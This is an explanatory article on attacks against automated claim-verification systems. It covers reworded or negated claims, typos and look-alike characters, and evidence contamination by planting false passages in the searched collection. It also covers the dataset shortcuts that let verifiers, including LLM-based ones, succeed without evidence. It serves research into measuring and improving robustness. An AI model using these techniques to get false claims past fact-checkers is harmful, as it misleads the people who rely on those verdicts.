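# Adversarial robustness of automated claim verification without loss of ordinary accuracy

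## What does a claim-verification system do, and what does it mean to attack one?

Automated claim verification uses software to decide whether written evidence supports a factual statement. The task comes from journalism, where checking a single claim can take a professional several hours or even days, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). Since about 2018, researchers have had enough labelled examples to train neural networks to do this, and many of the resulting systems score well on standard tests. Their scores tend to drop, sometimes by a lot, when somebody rewords the claim or tampers with the evidence. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving correct verdicts under that kind of interference. Developers can train for it, but many known methods make a system worse at ordinary claims, which are most of the claims a working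 system has to check.

### One claim through the pipeline

The claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" is false, because Peter Yates directed the 1968 film and D'Antoni produced it. Guo and colleagues describe the steps from a claim like this to a published verdict.

The first step is claim detection, in which the system picks out statements that somebody could check and that the public might want checked. "I woke up at 7 am today" doesn't qualify because nobody can collect the evidence, and "cubist art is beautiful" doesn't qualify because it is an opinion. The *Bullitt* claim is checkable, though people may disagree about its importance.

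Next, a component called the retriever searches a document collection for evidence. It usually finds a handful of documents and picks the most promising sentences from them. For this claim, a good retriever returns the opening sentence of the film's Wikipedia article, which names Yates as director and D'Antoni as producer.

The verifier then takes the claim and that sentence as input and outputs a verdict, which here should be that the evidence refutes the claim. A verifier that only counted matching words would get this wrong, because the sentence contains D'Antoni's name, the film's title and the words "directed by". Researchers call this task natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

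Some systems end by justifying their verdict. The simplest way is to display the retrieved sentence, which Guo and colleagues consider weak because it doesn't explain how the evidence led to the verdict. A useful justification for the *Bullitt* verdict would say that the article lists a different job for D'Antoni.

A verdict of "supported" is weaker than "true", because most systems assume without checking that their evidence source, such as Wikipedia, is reliable. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) also assumes that evidence documents are factual when it describes the pipeline. Anyone who can get a false sentence into the source can therefore cause a wrong answer without touching the model.

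### FEVER, and two ways to score a system

Most experiments on attacks use FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 claims that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built from the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages. Annotators read a sentence from a popular page, wrote short claims from it, and then wrote altered versions by paraphrasing, negating, swapping a name or relation, or making the claim broader or narrower. In a separate round, annotators who did not know the source sentence searched Wikipedia for evidence and labelled each claim SUPPORTS, REFUTES or NOT ENOUGH INFO. For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified their choice. About 17% of claims require combining evidence from several sentences. FEVER leaves out claim detection because it supplies the claims.

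The guidelines told annotators not to use their own knowledge. A sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships, so the guidelines advised choosing NOT ENOUGH INFO. The same reasoning could also apply to the *Bullitt* example, since a film can have two directors, but the dataset labels it REFUTES. When Thorne and colleagues inspected 227 examples, they found 91.2% fully correct. Most of the errors were in the choice of evidence, and only four labels were wrong.

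SUPPORTS accounts for 55% of the training examples. The test set has equal numbers of each label, so blind guessing scores about 33%.

Researchers can score a system on FEVER by giving the verifier each claim with the annotators' own evidence, known as gold evidence, and checking only the verdict, or by running the whole pipeline, in which the retriever must find the evidence. In the 2018 experiments, a verifier scored 80.82% on development data with gold evidence, but the full pipeline that used it got only 50.91% of test labels right. The figure fell to 31.87% under a stricter measure, now called the FEVER score, which counts a SUPPORTS or REFUTES verdict as correct only if the system also returns a complete set of correct evidence. Retrieval was the main source of error. In 58% of the 961 faulty predictions that the team examined, the retriever had found no correct evidence. By November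 2019, an entrant in a public competition had reached a FEVER score of 68.46%.

The apparent damage from an attack also depends on whether the verifier is given gold evidence or has to rely on a retriever. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, rewrote FEVER claims by rule and tested the same type of verifier in both settings. With gold evidence, its accuracy fell from 86.93% to 66.87%. With evidence from a simple word-matching retriever, it fell from 51.30% to 39.89%. The second drop is only about half as large, but that doesn't show that the pipeline is more robust, because it was already wrong on nearly half the claims and so had fewer correct answers for the attack to change.

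### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on ordinary, unaltered test inputs. Write $x_i$ for the $i$-th input (a claim with its evidence), $y_i$ for its correct label and $f$ for the verifier. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Then

$$A_{\text{clean}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i].$$

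Robust accuracy is the share of correct verdicts on inputs that somebody has altered to cause errors. In its strict form, the verifier earns credit for an example only if it survives every permitted alteration. Let $B(x_i)$ be the set of permitted versions of $x_i$, including $x_i$ itself, and let $y(x')$ be the correct label of the altered version $x'$:

$$A_{\text{worst}}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x'\in B(x_i)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y(x')].$$

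Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give the usual version of this measure for images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, as an error rate with the label held fixed. Strict robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because $B(x_i)$ contains the original input.

Researchers can rarely compute a text model's exact accuracy under the worst permitted attack, because there are too many possible rewrites to check. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace each word of a film review with one of a few similar words, and the median review had $10^{31}$ possible versions. FEVER claims average only about nine words, but eight substitutes per word would still allow up to about 400 million versions of a nine-word claim, not counting rewrites that change the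 sentence structure. Researchers can search for a version that the model gets wrong, but the search may miss one, so the measured accuracy can be too high. Jia and colleagues instead calculate a limit on how badly any permitted substitutions could affect the model. This guarantees a minimum accuracy, but the true accuracy may be higher because the model may be robust on examples where the calculation can't prove it.

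Most papers settle for less and score the verifier on a fixed set of $m$ altered inputs $x'_j$ with correct labels $y'_j$:

$$A_{\text{fixed}}(f)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[f(x'_j)=y'_j].$$

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) uses essentially this definition for language tasks in general. It can overstate robustness. Suppose the *Bullitt* claim has ten permitted rewordings and a verifier handles nine of them. A test set that includes one of the ten at random will show a success nine times out of ten. The strict measure records a failure because the verifier mishandles one rewording, which an opponent who can keep trying will find.

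### Alterations that keep the label and alterations that change it

The formulas score each verdict against the label that is correct *after* the alteration, which matters because some alterations change the label. Thorne and Vlachos rewrote the *Bullitt* claim in two ways. "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni, it is called Bullitt" keeps the meaning, so the evidence still refutes it and the verifier should keep its verdict. "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" reverses the meaning, so the verifier should switch to SUPPORTS. Of the 65 rewriting rules in their experiment, 23 kept the label and 42 reversed it.

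A verifier can fail by changing its verdict after an edit that doesn't affect the correct answer, or by keeping its verdict after an edit that does. Tramèr and colleagues call these failures excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance. Their example of excessive invariance is a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, while the classifier still labels it a 3. Adding the word "not" to an English claim can similarly reverse its meaning with only three letters. A test built only from rewrites that preserve the correct label would give a perfect score to a verifier that ignored all small changes, provided that its original verdicts were right.

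Changing the evidence can also change the label. If the article credited D'Antoni as director and Yates as producer, the correct label for the original claim would be SUPPORTS. Two nearly identical pieces of evidence that lead to different verdicts on the same claim form a contrastive pair.

Someone has to check the rewritten claims and their new labels, because otherwise a low score may reflect bad test items as much as a bad verifier. Wang and colleagues cite work on common text-altering techniques in which a significant portion of the changes meant to preserve the label did not. Thorne and Vlachos inspected 300 of their rewritten claims and rejected 10% as nonsensical or ungrammatical, mostly because a rule had used "it" for a person.

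### What an attacker can alter

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) collects 53 attacks from the literature and sorts them by target. Only 13 of these attacks have a tested defence.

Most of them, 38, target the claim. The attacker rewords an existing claim or writes a new one that requires difficult reasoning. The retriever uses the claim as its search query, so a change of wording can do harm before the verifier receives any evidence. For example, replacing "Harvard University" with "university" makes the right page much harder to find.

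Another 13 target the evidence and leave the claim unchanged. An attacker might edit a relevant passage so that the retriever misses it. An attacker might also plant false or misleading passages in the searched collection, which is called evidence contamination. For *Bullitt*, that could mean adding an article that names D'Antoni as the director.

The remaining two attacks build new claim-evidence pairs. They start from an original pair and write a second one that has the same label but states contrary facts. Crossing the two gives four combinations, as with *Bullitt*:

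| | Evidence: Yates directed, D'Antoni produced | Evidence: D'Antoni directed, Yates produced |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: D'Antoni directed *Bullitt* | REFUTES | SUPPORTS |
| Claim: Yates directed *Bullitt* | SUPPORTS | REFUTES |

In a symmetric test set of claim-evidence pairs, each claim appears once with each label, and so does each piece of evidence. Neither the claim alone nor the evidence alone therefore helps predict the label.

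### What an attacker knows, and when the attack happens

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals, but may be able to submit inputs and read the answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical, and white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the strongest possible attacker.

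An attacker may know a claim-verification pipeline's retriever but not its verifier, so access to each has to be considered separately, as Liu and colleagues do. Nearly all attacks on claims assume black-box access to both components. Several attacks on evidence have also had white-box access to the retriever, but white-box attacks on the verifier remain rare. Published robust accuracies therefore mostly measure performance against attackers with limited information, and better-informed attackers could do more damage.

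Attackers had limited access to the systems they targeted in a 2019 competition, described in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019). The organisers hosted eight verification systems and let attackers submit 50 trial claims twice a day. Attackers saw only each system's score, not how it worked. They then submitted up to 1,000 claims each, which the organisers checked for correctness. The system with the best ordinary FEVER score, 68.46%, scored 35.82% on the attackers' claims, after weighting for how many of each attacker's claims were valid. Another system scored slightly higher on those claims, at 37.31%, although its ordinary score was only 57.36%. Because every system faced the same final set of claims, the contest measured performance on a fixed set, not the strict worst case.

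Attacks also differ in when they happen. At training time, an attacker may corrupt the examples or labels from which a model learns, and NIST reserves the word "poisoning" for attacks at this stage. At test time, the attacker changes what the trained model reads. Liu and colleagues use "evidence poisoning" to mean planting passages in the searched collection, but under NIST's scheme this would be a test-time attack because it leaves the trained verifier unchanged.

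### Two meanings of "robust"

Symmetric pairs fit oddly into a list of attacks. Building them required no access to any model, and they were not meant to get a false claim past a fact-checker. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) introduced them to expose claim-only bias, a pattern in a dataset that lets a model predict the verdict from the claim's wording without using the evidence. The paper also offers a training method for "more robust generalization", meaning that the verifier should still work when that pattern is absent. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) describes the pairs as an unbiased evaluation set, and *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) uses them for out-of-distribution evaluation, which tests a model on data that differ systematically from its training data. Liu and colleagues, writing six years after the pairs were published, list them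 as an attack.

Both meanings of robustness can fit into a single framework. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) proposes treating deliberate alterations as another kind of shift away from the training data, and Wang and colleagues suggest much the same. This framework doesn't settle whether progress on one kind of robustness carries over to the other, which is an empirical question. Wang and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers in which robustness to artificial changes brought little or no robustness to natural ones. They found the question largely unexplored for language as of 2021.

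The two kinds of robustness are also likely to diverge in claim verification, because a test set without shortcuts is fixed, whereas an opponent keeps looking for whatever still works. Symmetric pairs reward a verifier for ignoring the claim's wording and following the evidence, but a verifier that has learned to do this may reach the wrong verdict by relying on a planted article about D'Antoni. Each use of "robust" therefore needs to specify whether it means robust to a deliberate opponent, with stated access and permitted changes, or robust to the loss of a particular shortcut.

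## Why do verifiers with high benchmark scores fail on altered pairs?

A verifier can label most FEVER claims correctly without evidence. Tal Schuster, Darsh Shah and their colleagues at MIT found this in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, the 2019 paper that introduced symmetric pairs. They trained the language model BERT on the claims alone, and it labeled 61.7% of the development claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. NSMN, the verifier from the leading system in the first FEVER competition, also used the evidence and scored 69.7%, only eight points higher. An older verifier scored 52.1% with evidence, well below BERT's score without it.

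A better model gains much more from the evidence than these comparisons suggest. Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, ran a similar test with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. It scored 61.50% from the claims alone and 88.93% with evidence. The gap is smaller when the test leaves out NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, as many later experiments do. RoBERTa then scored 79.09% from the claims alone, where random guessing would score 50%, and 92.24% with evidence.

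### The phrases that give the answer away

To find out what the claim-only model was using, the MIT team counted which two-word phrases go with which label. The obvious statistic is the share of a phrase's occurrences that carry a given label. For a phrase $w$ and a label $l$,

$$p(l\mid w)=\frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)}.$$

This favours rare phrases. One that occurs a single time, in a REFUTES claim, gets a perfect 1 but is almost no use for predicting anything else. The team therefore ranked phrases by local mutual information, which also takes account of how common they are:

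$$\text{LMI}(w,l)=\frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{N}\,\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}.$$

$N$ is the number of phrase occurrences in the dataset, and $p(l)$ is the label's overall share of the data. The logarithm is zero when a phrase appears with the label at the average rate, and it grows as the association gets stronger. The fraction in front of it ranks rare phrases lower.

The top phrase for REFUTES was "did not". In the training data, 83% of its occurrences were in REFUTES claims, and in the development data 90% were. Only about 20% of training claims have that label, so the phrase makes it roughly four times as likely. Most of the other leading phrases are also negations of some kind:

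| Phrase in the claim | Share with REFUTES, training | Share with REFUTES, development |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| yet to | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| refused to | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| failed to | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| unable to | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| to be | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The MIT team blame the way annotators wrote false claims. Adding "did not" or "failed to" is about the quickest way to make a true claim from Wikipedia false. If annotators had negated false statements just as often, these phrases would also have appeared in many true claims and would not have predicted the label. The cues for the other two labels are weaker and less consistent between the training and development sets. For example, claims containing "at least" are labeled SUPPORTS 72% of the time in the training set but only 48% of the time in the development set.

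An ordinary test score can't expose this problem, because the development claims came from the same procedure as the training claims and contain the same cues. For the 50 to 100 phrases most tied to REFUTES or SUPPORTS, the label shares in the training and development sets correlated at between 0.5 and 0.8. The team estimated that such phrases could reveal the label of 34.3% of REFUTES claims in the development data, 32.8% of SUPPORTS claims and 16.2% of NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. Ordinary training doesn't discourage a model from using these phrases either, because it rewards correct labels however the model reaches them, and spotting "did not" is easier than comparing the claim with the evidence.

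### Wording or knowledge of the world?

Another possible explanation for the 61.7% is that BERT recognised some claims as false, since it learned language partly from Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's facts. The MIT team tested this with InferSent, an older type of sentence classifier. They trained two claim-only versions, one starting from GloVe vectors and the other from random numbers. GloVe vectors represent words as numbers learned from a large body of text, so they carry some information about the world.

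The claim-only model scored 57.3% with GloVe word vectors and 54.1% with random ones. Prior knowledge in the GloVe vectors therefore added about three points, while the random version still beat the 33.3% baseline by almost 21 points. The team concluded that world knowledge was not the main reason for the model's success.

That seems right for these models, though the test leaves some doubt. GloVe vectors hold far less information than BERT, so the comparison can't show how much of BERT's extra 4.4 points came from remembered facts. The random version could also have learned associations with particular people from FEVER's training claims. "Tim Rice" and "Will Ferrell" rank among the top cues for NOT ENOUGH INFO, but neither name occurs in the development claims, so those two at least can't have helped. The result is weak evidence about today's language models, which have absorbed much more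 information.

### Building a symmetric group

The MIT team wanted a test in which neither wording nor memory would be enough. One of their published examples shows how they built it:

1. They took an original pair from FEVER. The claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" came with a sentence saying that he joined Plato's Academy there and stayed until he was 37. The label is SUPPORTS.
2. They wrote a second pair with the same label but the contrary fact. The new claim is "Aristotle did not visit Athens", and in the invented evidence he misses his chance to join the Academy and never goes to the city. The label is again SUPPORTS.
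3. They matched the new claim with the original evidence, which gives REFUTES.
4. They matched the original claim with the invented evidence, which also gives REFUTES.

"Did not" now appears once with each label, and so does every other phrase in the group. Suppose a model $g$ sees only the claim $c$. It has to give the same answer both times the claim comes up, so its average score on that claim is

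$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\mathbf{1}[g(c)=\text{SUPPORTS}]+\mathbf{1}[g(c)=\text{REFUTES}]\Big)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

as long as it picks one of these two labels. It will score exactly 50% on the whole set, however many cues it has learned. Knowing the facts doesn't help either. A model that has memorised Aristotle's biography will accept "spent time in Athens" both times and be wrong once.

The full set has 956 pairs, built from 99 SUPPORTS and 140 REFUTES originals. It leaves out NOT ENOUGH INFO cases because the team considered them easy to generate. Two people labelled a random sample of 285 pairs and found typos or small grammatical errors in 2% of them. Their labels matched the intended ones 94% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.88. Bad labels can therefore explain only a small part of a large drop in accuracy.

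### How far the scores fell

The drop was large for all three verifiers that the team tested, including ESIM, the design on which NSMN was based:

| Verifier | FEVER development data, two labels | Newly generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

BERT's lead of more than four points over NSMN on ordinary data disappeared on the new pairs.

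The right-hand column covers only the generated pairs, not all 956. The team chose the originals from cases that NSMN already judged correctly, so it scores 100% on them by design. They did this to measure the drop on new pairs, not to make the set as hard as possible. If the generated pairs are the three new ones in each group, NSMN's accuracy on the complete set is about 69%.

The 50% guarantee doesn't apply to the generated pairs alone. If a claim-only model gets the original Aristotle pair right, it must get the same claim wrong when it comes with the invented evidence. It also gets the "did not" claim right once and wrong once, so it scores one out of three on the generated pairs. NSMN scored 58.7%, which is much better, so it was using the evidence some of the time.

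Give-away phrases probably explain only part of the drop. Re-weighting the training examples to weaken these cues raised accuracy on the new pairs by just over three points, which suggests that the phrases contributed. Unfamiliar vocabulary isn't a cause, since all the words in the new pairs also occur in FEVER. But the invented evidence contradicts real facts, and a model that has memorized those facts may rely on them instead. A model that neglects the evidence will score poorly on the symmetric set whether it relies on wording or on memory, so a low score doesn't show which is responsible.

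The verifiers that replaced these did better even without special training. On a later release of the symmetric pairs, Thorne and Vlachos measured accuracies of 74.77% for BERT and 78.34% for RoBERTa, compared with 86.88% and 88.12% on ordinary FEVER data. Some of the improvement over the 2019 results may come from the different test pairs.

### One claim, two versions of the evidence

Average accuracy can hide how often a verifier fails to respond to a change in the evidence. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) measured this by having annotators edit the evidence for FEVER claims so that the correct verdict reversed. They then gave a verifier each claim twice, once with each version of the evidence, and counted how often its answer changed.

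In each contrastive pair, the claim stays the same but the evidence changes, and the verifier's answer should change with it. A small version of ALBERT, trained only on FEVER, reached 95.07% accuracy on ordinary FEVER data but changed its answer on just 56% of these pairs. A larger version reached 96.47% on ordinary data and changed its answer on 65% of the pairs. A model that ignored the evidence would never change its answer, so both versions used it to some extent.

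Failing to switch lowers a verifier's accuracy less than one might expect, because an unchanged answer is still right for one of the two versions. Suppose a verifier switches correctly on 56% of pairs and gives the same answer twice on the other 44%. Its average accuracy is then 56% plus half of 44%, or 78%. The smaller ALBERT scored 79.18% on the synthetic part of VitaminC, the dataset this team built from edited evidence. That score is consistent with giving the same answer twice on almost half the pairs.

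### The same weakness in other datasets

FEVER's claims are artificial, so its cues might just be a product of how people wrote them. In an appendix, Thorne and Vlachos compared claim-only and two-input versions of RoBERTa on two collections of real-world claims:

| Dataset | Claim only | Claim and second text |
|---|---|---|
| Liar-Plus | 28.74% | 20.48% |
| Liar-Plus, true or false only | 72.59% | 70.48% |
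| MultiFC | 46.02% | 44.83% |
| FEVER | 61.50% | 88.93% |

The second text lowered the score on the real-world claims. Thorne and Vlachos explain that this text isn't proper evidence in either dataset, so it is of little use to a model. They think the bias in the real-world claims reflects political viewpoints, while FEVER's comes from annotators' mental shortcuts, and they consider FEVER's more serious. The appendix doesn't include the score from always choosing the most common label. Without that baseline, it's hard to say how much of the 72.59% comes from wording and how much from an uneven mix of true and false claims.

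Claims written by expert annotators also contain cues to their labels. SciFact is a set of scientific claims with hand-written negations. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* reports that claim-only models, which don't see the evidence, scored well above random guessing and above always choosing the most common label on it. Those trained on automatically generated claims scored much closer to random guessing on the same test. That may mean the generated claims lacked such cues, or just that they were too different from SciFact's claims for what the models learned to transfer.

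However, having language models write the examples doesn't reliably remove words that give away the label. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) examines natural language inference data written by language models, where a "hypothesis" plays the part of the claim. Classifiers given only the hypothesis could still use give-away words, such as the capitalised word "There", which indicated that the hypothesis followed from the text paired with it. These classifiers did much better on data from other language models than on an older dataset written by people, so language models seem to have some of these word patterns in common.

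In the most detailed replication, *Do We Need Language-Specific Fact-Checking Models?*, Zhang, Guo and Vlachos (2024) studied CHEF, a Chinese dataset of real claims with hand-labelled evidence. The strongest cues were topics, not negations. Words such as "virus" and "vaccine" were associated with refuted claims, while 92% of the occurrences of "Ministry of Foreign Affairs" were in supported ones. They suggest that fact-checkers in China tend to avoid criticising politics and the economy and concentrate on everyday matters such as health. The choice of which claims to check can therefore create strong shortcuts even in datasets of real claims.

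Zhang and colleagues then used GPT-4 to expand 250 original pairs into a symmetric set of 1,000. Two native speakers checked a quarter of the set and agreed with the labels 89% of the time, slightly less than for the English set. The best verifier, a Chinese version of DeBERTa, scored 86.69% on the original pairs but 57.84% on the 750 new ones, for an overall score of 65.01%.

Older designs did worse. A Chinese BERT scored 76.35% on the originals and 38.56% on the new pairs, which is below chance, as expected of a model that judges by the claim. On all 1,000 pairs it scored 49.06%, and two other verifiers scored 49.59% and 51.01%. A model that ignores the evidence scores 50% on a complete symmetric set, so these three gained almost nothing from the evidence.

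### Language models that may already know the answer

The shortcut still works on FEVER with more recent models. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) trained three verifiers, two of them built on language models with seven or eight billion parameters. Given only the unaltered claim, the verifiers scored 81% to 84% on a balanced set of SUPPORTS and REFUTES claims. With gold evidence, they scored 90% to 94%. On FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER with longer claims and evidence from tables as well as text, the claim-only scores were only 62% to 65%, on a test set where 53% of claims were true. The size of the bias depends heavily on how the dataset was built.

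Training on a dataset teaches a model the cues in it, so these scores reflect both wording cues and stored facts. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing five Llama and Qwen models without training them on the task. Given only the claim, the models scored 61% to 64% on a balanced sample of FEVEROUS, close to the trained verifiers. Evidence raised the scores to between 76% and 82%.

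The same models scored 72% to 83% on climate claims without evidence, but the precision and recall figures imply that about 72% of those claims have the same label, so the weakest model did no better than always giving that label. Bernardelle and colleagues also forced each model to choose between SUPPORTS and REFUTES. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) let Llama 3.1 answer that it had too little evidence, and it did so for nearly half of the claims. It gave a verdict on the rest from memory.

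Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tried to isolate memory by hiding the names in 2,554 real-world claims. They gave Qwen3-14B no evidence and asked it whether each claim was true. Hiding the names lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 71.0% to 67.8%. But the share of true claims it recognised as true fell from 42% to 13%, while the share of false claims it rejected rose from 85% to 94%. Because 68% of the claims were false, these changes nearly cancelled out in the overall accuracy.

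A claim without names is also harder to judge, so a drop alone doesn't prove that the model relied on memorized outcomes. As a control, Lu and Setiawan used GPT-2-XL, whose training data ended in 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. It accepted more of the true claims, not fewer, once the names were hidden. Qwen's confidence fell about three times as much on true claims as on false ones, while GPT-2-XL's shifted by nearly the same amount on both.

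This is decent evidence of memory, but the control is weak. GPT-2-XL was less accurate than a model that always answers "false", and it may not detect when masking has made a claim nonsensical. In this experiment, the masking software labelled COVID-19 as a person, so one true claim became a statement that Russia had developed a vaccine to fight a person. Qwen's low confidence in that altered claim was justified whether or not it had memorized the original.

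Using only claims from after a model's training period helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model needs the evidence to judge them. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found that some newly published claims refer directly to older facts, and that a model can settle others by combining several older facts.

A more direct test is to remove the evidence and see whether the verdict changes. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked each model for a verdict and the sentences supporting it, deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating the deletion four times in all. Once the evidence is gone, the verdict should become NOT ENOUGH INFO. Measured against the original FEVER labels, however, Llama-3.1-8B kept 56% of its accuracy after the first deletion and 32% after the fourth. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite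 kept 25% and then 2%.

The first of these figures can be misleading, because FEVER's annotators didn't mark every useful sentence and a model may have found one they missed. This explanation becomes less plausible with each deletion. Ordinary training on FEVER made the problem much worse. It raised Llama's accuracy from 83.08% to 96.18%, but the trained model kept 89% of that accuracy after four deletions.

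Deng and colleagues attribute this persistence to stored knowledge. Two other causes are possible in the trained model. Its training data included thousands of FEVER claims, so it could have learned the same give-away phrases that BERT learned in 2019. The team also left NOT ENOUGH INFO claims out of that data, so the model had no examples of when to withhold a verdict.

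## Which changes to a claim mislead verifiers, and by how much?

An attacker who controls only the wording of a claim can mislead both the retriever and the verifier. Light typos and neutral paraphrases lower the accuracy of recent trained verifiers by up to about seven points when the verifiers have the right evidence, and persuasive rewording lowers it by roughly 9 to 18 points. Some edits harm the retriever more than the verifier. Others seem more harmful than they are because they change the correct verdict, but experimenters still score against the old one.

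### Spelling and characters

A typo rarely confuses a human reader, but it changes how a language model splits up the text, so the model may fail to recognize a misspelled name. In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) made 17 kinds of small edit (16 by their own count) to FEVER claims and left the evidence unchanged. Some edits affect whole words, for example by repeating one or jumbling their order. Others double a letter, scramble the letters in a word, or replace letters with look-alikes from other alphabets or with digits, as in "5candal is a M3xican band".

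They compared a BERT verifier trained on FEVER with three language models that they did not train on the task. The language models received instructions alone (zero-shot), instructions with two solved examples per label (few-shot), or instructions to think step by step (chain-of-thought). These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Edit to the claim | BERT, trained | Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | Gemma 7B, zero-shot | Mistral 7B, zero-shot | Mistral 7B, few-shot | Mistral 7B, chain-of-thought |
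|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 57.4 | 77.4 | 72.7 | 83.8 | 81.1 |
| Contractions ("didn't") | 81.4 | 47.6 | 75.7 | 70.3 | 81.9 | 76.0 |
| Typos | 75.0 | 44.2 | 72.1 | 67.0 | 78.2 | 73.5 |
| Swapped letters | 71.9 | 39.1 | 70.4 | 65.7 | 74.6 | 71.9 |
| Look-alike letters, 50% setting | 70.9 | 47.5 | 66.7 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 65.3 |
| Digits for letters, 50% setting | 48.7 | 37.5 | 50.9 | 46.6 | 43.0 | 42.7 |

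Adding solved examples to the prompt raised Mistral's accuracy on unaltered claims by 11 points, but under heavy digit substitution, Mistral did slightly worse with the examples than with instructions alone. Prompting it to think step by step didn't protect it either.

The mildest edits have suspiciously large effects. Adding contractions, expanding them and writing numbers as words each appear to lower BERT's score by almost 13 points, although each edit probably leaves most short claims unchanged. With solved examples in the prompt, Gemma scored 49.5% after contractions but 56.4% after swapped letters, which is hard to explain by the edits alone. The clean and altered test sets may differ in some other way. If so, the ten-point gap between BERT's scores on contractions and swapped letters is a safer estimate of the damage from swapping than the full drop from 94%.

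Leite and colleagues found smaller losses when they put typos into about one word in ten. With gold evidence, scores on FEVER fell from 94.3% to 86.9% for their trained RoBERTa verifier, from 90.3% to 84.7% for Llama-3-8B, and from 91.4% to 87.9% for Mistral-7B. The typos also hurt BM25, a retriever that matches keywords. When it could return five pages, its recall (the share of the needed evidence it found) fell by 11 points on FEVER and 2 on FEVEROUS.

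Spelling changes usually keep a claim's correct label, but swapping two characters can turn one number into another. In one of Mamta and Cocarascu's published examples, a swap changed 1997 to 1979 in the claim "1997 was the year No Way Out was released". Llama and Gemma returned REFUTES, which is right for the new claim, but their answers counted as errors because the test label was still SUPPORTS.

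### Paraphrase and informal wording

In 2019, Thorne and Vlachos used simple rules to rewrite 2,708 FEVER claims into 29,495 new ones. The four leading systems from the first FEVER contest lost between 19 and 29 percentage points of accuracy on a balanced selection. Athene lost the most, falling from 67.96% to 38.80%.

Negations misled an ESIM verifier more than paraphrases did. Given gold evidence, the verifier lost 16 points on paraphrases, 31 on simple negations and 33 on negations that also changed the sentence structure. Thorne and Vlachos suggest that the models relied on word overlap, which a negation barely changes.

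The full systems failed at different stages. Athene's retriever still found about 87% of the evidence after the rewrites, but its verifier labelled most of the rewritten claims SUPPORTS. Papelo's retriever chose sentences with a classifier trained on FEVER, and its recall fell from 69% to 48%. With less evidence, Papelo mostly answered NOT ENOUGH INFO, which helped its score because a third of the balanced claims had that label. The other systems relied more on keyword search, and their recall fell by six points or less.

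Informal wording makes keyword search miss more evidence. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?*, rewrote FEVER claims as conversational remarks. "Kung Fu Panda was released in theaters in 2006" became "Have you watched Kung Fu Panda? It came out in 2006." A retriever that searches Wikipedia for names and phrases from the claim had 90.0% recall on the original claims and 72.2% on the rewritten ones. Even fillers such as "yeah" and "you know" could disrupt its search.

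Kim and colleagues checked their labels more carefully than most. A dialogue model wrote hundreds of versions of each claim, and automatic filters kept about 6%, removing copies, versions that had lost a name and versions whose meaning had changed. Human raters gave the expected verdict on 82% of a sample of the versions that were kept, compared with 50% of the rejected versions and 96% of the original FEVER claims. Because 82% is still low, annotators then checked every SUPPORTS and REFUTES claim in the test set by hand. Some of the published rewrites are still odd. For example, a claim that Google Search displays film times became a remark by someone who might use it to choose a film, which is closer to a plan than to a statement of fact.

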